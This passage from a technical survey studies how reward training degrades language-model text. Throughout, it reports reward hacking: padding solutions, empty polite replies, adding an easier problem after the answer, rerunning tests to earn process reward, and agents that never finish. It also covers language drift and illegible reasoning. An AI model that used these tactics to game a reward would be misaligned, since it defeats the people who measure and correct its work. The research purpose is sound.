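| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then gave little benefit beyond that of the outcome reward. Across six models, using Clip and Delta together changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the models always generated the most likely token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points with random sampling.

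Gao and colleagues also tested two older remedies on solutions they had padded by hand. With a penalty for each step, solutions padded with nonsense still earned more reward than the originals. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times. If that sentence scores higher than the others, each repetition raises the average.

### Why Delta is not potential-based shaping

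Delta looks like potential-based shaping because both use differences between neighbouring scores. The table compares them, using the process score as the potential and setting the finished text's potential to zero.

| Method | Reward for step *k* | Sum from step *k* onward |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | *r*<sub>k</sub> − *r*<sub>k−1</sub> | −*r*<sub>k−1</sub> |
| Delta | *r*<sub>k</sub> − *r*<sub>k+1</sub> | *r*<sub>k</sub> |

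The potential-based sum is only a baseline, so it leaves the average update unchanged. Delta reverses the sign of the difference, and its rewards sum to the score of the step itself. Delta therefore pushes the policy toward steps that the process reward model rates highly, and the invariance theorem does not protect against errors in those ratings.

A Delta reward also depends on a step that the model has not yet written. Trainers normally ignore earlier rewards when they update a step, because the step can't affect them. Under Delta, a step does affect an earlier reward, since the score of step *k* is subtracted from the reward for step *k* − 1. When the rewards are added up over the whole solution, everything cancels except the first step's score and the outcome reward. Gao and colleagues cite this total to show that the return has an upper limit. But the update doesn't maximise that total.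 If it did, no score after the first would matter. Each step keeps credit for its own score only because the update leaves out the earlier reward that would cancel it.

Delta leaves a small incentive to keep writing, because an empty step that scores 0.2 gets that credit in addition to credit for correctness, while a final step gets credit only for correctness. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no step can then score above zero. This may be why Clip and Delta together performed best when the model always chose the most likely token, although they beat Delta alone by less than a point.

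### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the score of the weakest step. Researchers often rank finished solutions this way when they choose the best of several. In the training version, called PURE, the return for every step up to and including the weakest is the weakest step's score. Later steps get zero, because they did not contribute to it. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

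$$r^*_k=\frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_k$$

With the paper's setting of *T* = 0.1, step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 give the third step a weight above 0.99, and the weighted scores add up to about 0.10.

The next table applies each rule to three solutions, leaving out the outcome reward. The padded solution consists of the five sound steps and fifty useless ones that the reward model mistakenly scores at 0.95.

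| Rule | Five sound steps | Fifty empty steps at 0.2 | Padded solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 10 | 52.25 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | 0 | −35 | 0 |
| Delta, whole solution | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Weakest step | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Clip, Delta and the weakest-step rule all rank the sound solution above the empty one and stop padding from increasing the return. None of them ranks the sound solution above the padded one, because the scorer doesn't distinguish between them. Limiting the return fixes only failures caused by adding up scores.

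Cheng and colleagues tested the weakest-step rule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward model trained on human labels. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. With the weakest-step rule, and without using correct answers in training, the best saved version reached 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from training on correctness. But by update 270 this policy was also exploiting the reward model, and the process reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply.

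Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 percent. Most of the five-point lead over rewarding correctness alone comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5 percent instead of 60. On the other four, the average lead was only 0.6 points. Two other models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points on average, so the benefit of combining the rewards is probably real but smaller than five points.

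### Three ways to avoid solving the problem

Cheng and colleagues describe three failures, each with a different cause. When scores were summed, the model learned to plan a solution without carrying it out. One nine-step example had three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. Summing made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solving steps less likely, so the easiest way for the model to improve its score was to stop after the plan. The weakest-step rule made all nine steps less likely, especially the first mistake.

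In another version, the model wrote its entire answer as one step because the baseline subtracted the other solutions' average step score once for every step. Suppose this average is 0.3 and two solutions each have weighted scores that add up to 0.9. After the subtraction, a solution with one step has 0.6 and a solution with six steps has −0.9. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token instead of per step.

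The third failure was an answer with no solution steps, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. A polite phrase scores well because it contains no mathematical error. Checking some of the final answers fixes this, but changing how the trainer combines scores can't.

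*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour with other scorers. One policy collapsed into empty or very short replies after about 30 iterations, and another eventually wrote a single step and stopped.

Even when a reward depends on a correct final answer, it can reinforce repetitive text. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in a run that also rewarded correct answers, training collapsed at update 365. Long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers had begun to earn the outcome reward, and within five updates almost all of the model's output was repetitive. Withholding the reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model switched to forms of repetition that the detector missed.

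### Wrong scores under a bounded reward

Later experiments produced similar failures with rewards that could not grow with length. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model that writes out a check of each step and then scores the solution 0 or 1. Within 50 to 100 updates, the policy earned a perfect reward while its accuracy fell to nearly zero. It had learned to attempt the problem and then add a different one that it could solve.

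In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop for coffee. The correct answer is 204. The model answered 2.5, then multiplied a pair of numbers by −1/2, which the task didn't require, and received the full reward of 1. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving zero to any text with more than one final answer or with anything written after the final answer. With these format checks, the policy averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on the true answers.

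They also tried a reward made up of 60 percent verdict and 40 percent share of correct steps. This too has a maximum of 1, but splitting the easy parts into more steps makes a mistake count for less. With one wrong step, the share of correct steps is 0.8 in a five-step solution and 0.95 in a twenty-step one. The model solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, reaching the same answer both times.

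Another formula had the opposite effect. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution and compared the results across the whole group. A correct step in a 20-step solution earned 1/20, while a solution written as a single step could earn 1, so the model learned to write only one step.

The scorer can also be wrong about the mathematics itself. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems using only process rewards. For one reward model they used the score of the last step, and for another the score of the weakest step, so extra steps could not add to the total. Rewards still rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. One scorer encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged text that avoided errors by being minimal. A model this small would solve few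 AIME problems anyway, so the important result is that the reward nearly reached its maximum without a matching rise in accuracy.

Repetition can also mislead a judge that compares texts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model writes critiques and earns a process reward for matching human ones. At first the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, so the model learned to list far too many points. A measure that also penalised unmatched points worked for longer, but then the model began to repeat the same critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Instructing the judge to look for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques fixed this.

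### Agents that never finish

In software tasks, an agent can collect a process reward by performing the expected actions without making progress. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest code, which an agent can satisfy by running the same test command several times. The proposed safeguard uses fixed rules to detect such patterns and gives each step either −1 or 0. As with Clip, an agent can't increase this part of its reward by adding steps.

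Useful work can also become excessive. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The agent inspects footage with software tools and must deliver an edit before its budget runs out. A judge model scores every turn, and the trainer adds half of the normalised score to that turn's outcome advantage. The formula does not sum scores from later turns, so limiting such a sum would not have helped.

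The table gives results for 81 test tasks, each attempted four times. The overall score covers four kinds of task, and the next column covers only the longest kind, in which the agent adds sound and transitions.

| Training | Overall score | Sound and transitions | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
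| With fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| With process reward faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed process reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a result. The judge rewarded looking at more footage as a sensible action, but each turn spent looking left less of the budget for finishing. After update 30, process rewards kept rising while outcome rewards fell.

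Zhao and colleagues got better results by fading out the process reward. They kept its weight at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next 10, and used only the outcome reward for the last 20. The agent kept much of its habit of inspecting footage but finished far more often. It still ran out of budget more often than the agent trained only on outcomes, so removing the process reward did not fully undo its effects.

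Almost all the benefit came from the longest tasks. On the other three kinds of task, the average was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with the outcome reward alone. Before training, the judge rated 17 percent of turns in the longest tasks as good and 36 percent as bad, while in the other tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones. An outcome reward credits all turns equally, so it is least informative when good and bad turns are mixed. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after seeing when the fixed reward began to fail, and another task might need a different schedule.

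### Stopping the credit at the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scorer a simpler task. A stronger model only has to find the first mistake in each failed solution. Unlike GRPO, Cliff then treats the tokens before that mistake differently from the rest.

The setting λ determines how much credit the correct beginning gets. Suppose a group contains two solutions of equal length, one correct and one that goes wrong halfway through. The table shows each token's advantage after Cliff subtracts the average over all tokens.

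| Part of the group | GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Failed solution, before the mistake | −1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Failed solution, from the mistake on | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

With λ = 1, a sound beginning earns as much per token as a correct solution. The model can then increase its reward by writing true but unnecessary sentences before the hard part. In one comparison on mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 1 lengthened the average solution from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7 to 64.0 percent. Ordinary GRPO reached 61.7 percent accuracy with an average of 1,279 tokens.

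Han and colleagues therefore used λ = 0 in their main experiments, which removes most of the penalty on the sound beginning but normally gives it no bonus. However, when a group's correct solutions are much shorter than its failed ones, subtracting the average can make the advantage of the sound beginning slightly positive, though by their analysis the update as a whole then favours shorter texts.

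A model could avoid mistakes by writing true statements up to the length limit without finishing the solution, so Cliff treats any solution that reaches the limit as wrong from its first token. Cliff also instructs the stronger model to count repetition and gibberish as mistakes.

Cliff still depends on accurately finding where a solution goes wrong. On 50 failed solutions that people had marked, three judge models were off by an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences when given a correct reference solution, and by 2.1 to 5.6 sentences when given an incorrect one. Cliff therefore uses the stronger model's judgement only on problems that model has solved correctly, and falls back on GRPO for the rest.

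Han and colleagues also trained models with the same judge rating only whole solutions, to separate the effect of locating mistakes from the effect of a stronger judge. Cliff's average accuracy was 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than that of these models on mathematics and 0 to 1.2 points higher on programming problems.

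## What counts as unnatural text, and how it is measured

Some of the texts that exploited progress rewards were single words or emoji, some repeated themselves, and some were fluent but irrelevant. "Unnatural" covers at least six faults, and a measure of one fault can miss the others or even improve while the others get worse. The table gives an invented example of each fault.

| Fault | Example | What may still be fine |
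|---|---|---|
| Improbable under the reference model | "At dawn the harbourmaster put the tide up for auction." | Grammar, meaning and quality |
| Ungrammatical | "Captain were bring ship home before storm." | The reader understands it |
| Repetitive | "The ship sailed home. The ship sailed home. The ship sailed home." | Every sentence is correct |
| Lacking variety | Every story, whatever the prompt, ends with "They sailed safely home." | Each story on its own |
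| Shifted meaning | "The crew dropped the lantern and the ship stayed put", from a model that calls anchors lanterns | Grammar and fluency |
| Hard to follow | "Mast nine, so ropes agree the Tuesday under." | Another model may be able to use it |

An improbable sentence can still be a good one. A new plot has to contain something to which the reference model assigns low probability, so a strict penalty on improbable text also discourages invention. Unlike the other faults, lack of variety is a property of a set of texts, so a reader can't detect it from a single text.

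### Probable but bad

Probability and quality can diverge widely when a model is rewarded for producing probable text. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to continue Wikipedia articles. The training maximized the text's probability under a second, frozen copy of the model.

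The trained model wrote in loops. In its article on the Alexander Briggs House, it wrote that the design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House", then repeated the opening paragraph again and again. Its text had an average log-probability per token of −0.19, compared with −1.95 for the human continuations (perplexities of about 1.2 and 7), so the loops scored far better by perplexity alone. But an AI judge rated 73 percent of the human texts as human-written and only 1 percent of the trained model's.

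### Three kinds of language drift

In *language drift*, a model's wording or word meanings move away from human language during training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) divide it into three kinds in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. They trained neural networks to play a guessing game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener must pick the right one. Both earn a reward if the listener succeeds.

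*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker, trained first to write captions and then on the game's reward alone, described a camping scene as "it is camping camping", repeating the last word many times. Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the log-probability of the whole message under an ordinary language model. This averaged −442 for the reward-trained speaker and about −9 for speakers trained only on captions. Repetitive text can be extremely improbable, like this message, or extremely probable, like the looping Wikipedia articles.

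*Semantic drift* is a mismatch between words and what they describe. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. To detect such errors, Lazaridou and colleagues used a language model that also takes the picture as input, and counted how many of the speaker's words appeared in human captions. An occasional misused word can easily have little effect on an average, and both measures hardly changed for this speaker. Its word overlap was 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the caption-only speakers.

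*Pragmatic drift* occurs when the trained listener interprets the speaker's message differently from a person. In one game, the message "Mike has a hat" was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which was meant, but the listener chose correctly. Training had apparently given the message a narrower meaning for the two networks, such as "Mike has a yellow hat". The speaker's messages were fluent and accurate because it could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene.

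Lazaridou and colleagues estimate pragmatic drift by subtracting the success rate of human listeners from that of the trained listener. When only the speaker's choice of caption was trainable, the trained listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and people 92 percent. When training also adjusted how both networks processed the pictures, the trained listener's rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent. The difference between the two rates therefore rose by 12 points, but 8 of those came from the trained listener's improvement, which could also happen if it learned to process the pictures better. Drift is clearest in a pair of networks that invented a code from scratch and succeeded 98 percent of the time with each other, while human listeners did no better than chance.

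Reasoning models may also shift the meaning of words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked a small model trained with an outcome reward to calculate the price of grooming a dog. The fee was $100, with a 30 percent discount. The model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" and then correctly answered $70, although the problem never mentions what the dog cost. A single sentence like this could be careless wording, but it would be a shift in meaning if the model regularly used the phrase this way.

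### Text that readers cannot follow

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the text that frontier reasoning models write before they answer. An AI judge scored its legibility by looking for meaningless text, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). Some models produced seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning.

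Removing these passages considerably reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the text is useful to the model even though people can't read it. That is plausible, but removing any text can disrupt the model's reasoning. The drop supports their interpretation only if removing the same amount of legible text reduces performance less.

In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found similar passages in the internal reasoning of other frontier models. Sullivan and Koller reprint an example from OpenAI's GPT-5 that came to light when the research organisation METR evaluated the model. The lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." appear shortly before the model turns to its final code.

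In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to rewrite long passages in a dense mixture of abbreviations, symbols, emoji and several languages. Across eight language models, the originals had perplexities of 7 to 15 and the rewritten versions 109 to 301. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the rewritten versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. The comparison used only ten passages with three questions each, and the style came from a prompt, not from reward training. Still, it shows that a model can use text that is improbable and that people find unreadable.

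Models also differ in how well they read such text and how legibly they write it. In a larger test, a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of questions correctly from the original passages, 90 percent from versions by GPT-5.4 and 70 percent from versions by Kimi. Part of the difference may be due to how much each writer compressed the text. Because readers differ, anyone who calls a text illegible needs to specify the reader.

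Grammatical text can be hard to follow too. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) searched conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models for constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. These include stacks of three or more nouns, nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it", and pairs of words that never occur together in a reference collection. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word pairs more often than human writers did. They also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, such as a conversation "eating its own tail".

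To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, so the same content could have been written more plainly. Since translation makes almost any text plainer, the comparison with human writing is better evidence. Neither comparison tested how well people understood the models' text. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of these constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, so the tendency doesn't grow with every release.

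### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence can measure either of two changes, depending on the order of the distributions. If π<sub>i</sub> is the policy's probability for outcome *i* and ρ<sub>i</sub> is the reference model's, the two versions are

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_i \pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}\qquad\qquad D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_i \rho_i\ln\frac{\rho_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose a story about a ship has three possible endings, each treated as a single token in the table. The reference model writes "came home" or "sank" about equally often and very rarely writes "home home home". A narrow policy has almost stopped writing "sank". A garbling policy writes "home home home" half the time.

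| | Reference model | Narrow policy | Garbling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "came home" | 0.50 | 0.989 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "sank" | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "home home home" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| *D*(π‖ρ), policy first | 0 | 0.67 | 1.61 |
| *D*(ρ‖π), reference first | 0 | 2.69 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity of the policy's text under the reference model | 2.1 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
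| Perplexity of the reference model's text under the policy | 2.1 | 31.1 | 4.0 |

With the policy first, the divergence penalizes text that the reference model would not write. The garbling policy's divergence is high because of "home home home", which contributes 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.01), or 1.96. The other two endings reduce the total slightly. With the reference model first, the divergence penalizes the policy for no longer writing what the reference model writes. The narrow policy's divergence is high because of "sank", which contributes 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.001), or 3.04.

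Researchers call the policy-first order *reverse* KL and the other *forward* KL, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same contrast. *TMPO* (2026), which is about fine-tuning diffusion models, considers a policy that completely stops producing a normal outcome. Forward KL then becomes infinite, while that outcome adds nothing to reverse KL. *TMPO* concludes that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single kind of output without penalty.

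This is a little too strong, because probability taken away from some outputs has to be added to others. A policy that always wrote "came home" would have a reverse KL of ln(1/0.50), or 0.69, which is small because the reference model writes that ending half the time. If a policy always wrote the same 100-token text, and the reference model gave each token a probability of one half, the reverse KL would be 69.

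Each perplexity in the table is related to one of the two divergences. The reference model's text stays the same, so its perplexity under the policy rises exactly when forward KL rises. The logarithm of the other perplexity, that of the policy's text under the reference model, is reverse KL plus the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are. When a policy loses variety, the fall in entropy can cancel the rise in reverse KL. This is why the narrow policy's text has the same perplexity as the reference model's own, and how the looping Wikipedia articles could score so well.

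Sullivan and Koller define language drift as forward KL, with human language in place of the reference model. If the reference column stood for human language, the narrow policy would have drifted four times as far as the policy that writes garbled text half the time. Their definition therefore captures the loss of human ways of writing better than it captures illegibility. Nobody can compute the distribution of human language, so in their experiments they test whether other models can guess an answer from part of the reasoning.

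### Perplexity on human text, and counting

In an early dialogue experiment, *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) compared perplexity with other signs of damage. Perplexity here measured how well a model still predicted human conversations after reinforcement learning on its individual words. In a travel-information task, the model's success rate rose from 61 to 79 percent, but its perplexity rose from 4.0 to 17.1. The model had learned to string together train numbers, places and days, which satisfied the program that checked for them.

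In a negotiation task, perplexity rose only from 5.2 to 8.2, but the number of different responses across all test scenarios fell from 109 to 5, which showed the damage more clearly. The model had learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until its simulated opponent gave in. Zhao and colleagues also plotted the highest reward that any saved version of the model achieved within each perplexity limit, to show when a higher reward came with worse language.

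Perplexity on human text can also miss damage. It stayed level for the reward-trained GPT-2 story model described earlier, while readers rated the grammar of its stories worse. One likely reason is that the test always gives the model human-written text to continue, whereas in use the model continues its own text, where one odd word can lead to another.

Repetition counts catch exact copies but miss a point repeated in different words, and they penalise a deliberate refrain. Counts of distinct words or responses would give random words the highest score. They also can't distinguish a new idea from a new phrasing of an old one. This matters for reasoning models because *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that training on checkable answers narrows the range of solutions compared with the base model.

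### Judges and second readers

Human ratings come closest to what most people mean by natural text, but they are expensive and depend on the question raters are asked. A rater who reads only one story can't notice that the others all end the same way. A rater may also find a description fluent without knowing it is wrong, which is why Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the game instead of rating the messages.

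AI judges are cheaper, but their ratings can be odd. In Rita and colleagues' summarisation task, the judge rated 80 percent of human summaries as natural, compared with 94 percent of those from the model before reward training and 98 percent of those from a version trained without a KL penalty. For the Wikipedia articles and film reviews, the judge at first gave human texts very low scores, so Rita and colleagues added a human-written example to the prompt. They consider such scores useful mainly for detecting extreme failures. Small differences therefore call for caution. One example is the 2.1-point drop in AI-rated legibility that *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports after training only for correct answers.

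Another approach is to test whether another model can use the text. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models longer and longer beginnings of correct solutions and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The solutions, about 84,000 in all, came from 12 open reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 at 81 percent, ranked eleventh by this measure, while Kimi K2 Thinking, at 70 percent, ranked first. Overall, solutions from more accurate models tended to help the small models less, but the correlation was only −0.39.

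A solution can score low on this test without being strangely worded, because a short solution that is clear to an expert may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. A solution could also score well just by stating the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only beginnings that didn't yet contain the answer, and the ranking stayed much the same.

A solution that readers can follow may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each reasoning step by how much it changed the chance of a correct answer. They then trained a model to estimate that importance from the text. Training improved the estimates considerably for incorrect solutions, but the estimates for correct ones remained far from the best possible, so the wording only partly reveals which steps mattered.

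## Why reward moves text away from human language

Researchers offer three explanations for faults like these. The first is that maximising an average reward favours one text over a variety of texts, which would make outputs more alike. The second is that a learned judge makes mistakes, and training makes the texts it overrates more common. The third is that a reward for the final answer does not depend on the words before it, which would allow odd reasoning before correct answers.

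### Collapse onto the best text

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that maximising reward alone ends in collapse. The training objective is an average reward, so any probability on a text that scores below the maximum reduces it. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie.

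Suppose one story ending earns 1 and ninety-nine other good endings earn 0.99 each. A generator that uses all hundred equally often averages 0.9901, while one that always writes the top ending averages 1. Most readers of a hundred stories would prefer the varied generator, but the objective favours the repetitive one. Korbak and colleagues stress that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Trying out every possible text during training would not change it either.

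They also consider the objection that someone who wants a translation or a summary may need only the single best one. They reply that a full range of outputs can show how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. Collapse explains why texts become alike, but it doesn't explain why they become garbled, since the one surviving text could be well written.

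The argument is weaker still for the many goals with a reward of 0 or 1, because all successful texts score the same. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that always succeeds then has the same average reward, whether it writes one correct text or all of them. A policy can still maximize the reward by collapsing to one text, but it no longer has to.

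Even so, models trained on such rewards often lose variety, which Dymetman attributes to the limits of the network. Ideally, training would remove the failures and keep the successful texts in their original proportions, but a network can rarely represent that result exactly, so training produces an imperfect policy instead. In his example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one policy stays close to the ideal proportions and succeeds 93 percent of the time. Another puts 88 percent of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98 percent of the time. Training with a weak KL penalty or none favors the second policy.

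Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find a cause in the update itself. They analyse a softmax with a separate score for each complete outcome. If *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* its advantage, exact gradient training changes the balance between outcomes *i* and *j* at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

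Suppose a model ends a ship story with "came home" 50 percent of the time, "reached port" 30 percent of the time and "sank" 20 percent of the time. The two happy endings get a reward of 1 and "sank" gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each happy ending has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each happy ending's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "came home" and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for "reached port". The more common ending therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, although their rewards are equal.

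Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but in this example it is slow, because the advantages shrink as the failures disappear. In the equation's solution, when "sank" has fallen to 1 percent, the split between the happy endings has moved from 63–37 to 79–21. It reaches 99–1 only when about 7 texts in a million still fail. Real training adds sampling noise, which can bring on the collapse sooner. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for varied choices. The equation describes a language model only loosely, because the model shares its parameters among all texts.

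### A judge that fails on new text

A reward model learns from texts that people have rated, and developers usually test it on more texts of the same kind. Reinforcement learning then changes what the generator writes, so the reward model soon has to score unfamiliar text. Training also reinforces text that the reward model overrates, so such text can become the most common output even if the error hardly affected the test. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with small models that completed Sudoku grids, since a program can check whether a grid is valid. They planted a different flaw in the reward model's training data for each experiment.

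| Flaw in the training data | Judge's accuracy in testing | Valid grids during reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of a million grids are invalid but marked valid, and only these end in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| 99.9% of the invalid grids repeat a number in the last row | 99.9% | About 7% |
| All grids end in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

In the experiment with the wrongly marked grids, the errors did far more harm in the reward than in a set of examples to imitate. When the generator was trained with the reward, about 85 percent of its grids came to end in 7, and the average reward rose above 0.8. A generator trained only to imitate the grids marked valid, including the 500 bad ones, succeeded 74.7 percent of the time.

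The problem also appeared in real language tasks. In one, the judge scored every word of a translation, using passages that experts had marked for errors. They had marked 98.3 percent of ellipses as free of error, and after training, more than three quarters of the sampled translations contained an ellipsis. The translations' BLEU score was 23.1 before reward training and never exceeded 21.0 afterward. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", which produced sentences such as "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". Both runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

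Gaps in the reward models' training data had similar effects. One reward model, which scored whether summaries were faithful to their sources, was trained on no summaries shorter than seven tokens. When a summarizer was trained on those scores, over 90 percent of its summaries had at most two tokens. A reward model for translation was trained on almost no repetitive text, and it scored long translations full of repeated phrases about the same as other translations. As the translator trained on these scores, its long translations became more repetitive while its average score improved.

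Not every error does this kind of damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge whose scores are all too high by the same amount. Such a judge ranks texts exactly as a perfect judge would, so choosing the best of many samples by its scores can't lower quality. Conversely, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accurate ranking, the usual test of a reward model, doesn't guarantee good training, because scores that barely differ give the generator little to learn from. The faulty-judge argument therefore also requires that the judge overrate something the generator can find and repeat.

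### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can go before a judge's errors outweigh its guidance. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. Its preferences served as training data for smaller judges, and the researchers then trained a generator against each small judge while tracking the large model's score as the true quality. In reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

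$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The true score rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the small judge's score keeps rising. Larger judges had a smaller β, which puts the peak higher and farther from the start. A generator five times as large gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

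Random noise alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. True quality then rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so it never falls as the score rises. A fall means that the judge's errors do more harm than independent noise would, as would happen if they were concentrated in the kinds of text that training moves toward.

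*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning became less accurate as its reward rose. Between updates 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50 to 33 percent. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so staying close to the starting model did not prevent the loss of accuracy. By the end of training, the model's answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

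The 2022 work found no simple rule for how the amount of training data for the judge affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people have compared *M* pairs of texts and the policy may move a KL divergence of *K* from its start, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

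Moving farther than the data supports therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss. When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

In their tests, a model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and the judges learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 99 percent of the variation in the best gain for the smallest judge. The plain logarithm of *M* fit almost as well for that judge, but the square root fit better for the larger ones. Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted samples from a fixed generator instead of training one, so they have not yet tested the rule on reinforcement learning.

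### A reward that ignores the wording

Leaving a model's reasoning unscored prevents a judge from overrating it but allows a different kind of drift. Sullivan and Koller consider models that write out their reasoning before answering, and that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Changing the reasoning without changing the chance of a correct answer leaves the expected reward the same, so the reward gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning close to human language.

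They formalize this in three theorems, again defining drift as forward KL from human language. The theorems assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has nonzero probability in human language.

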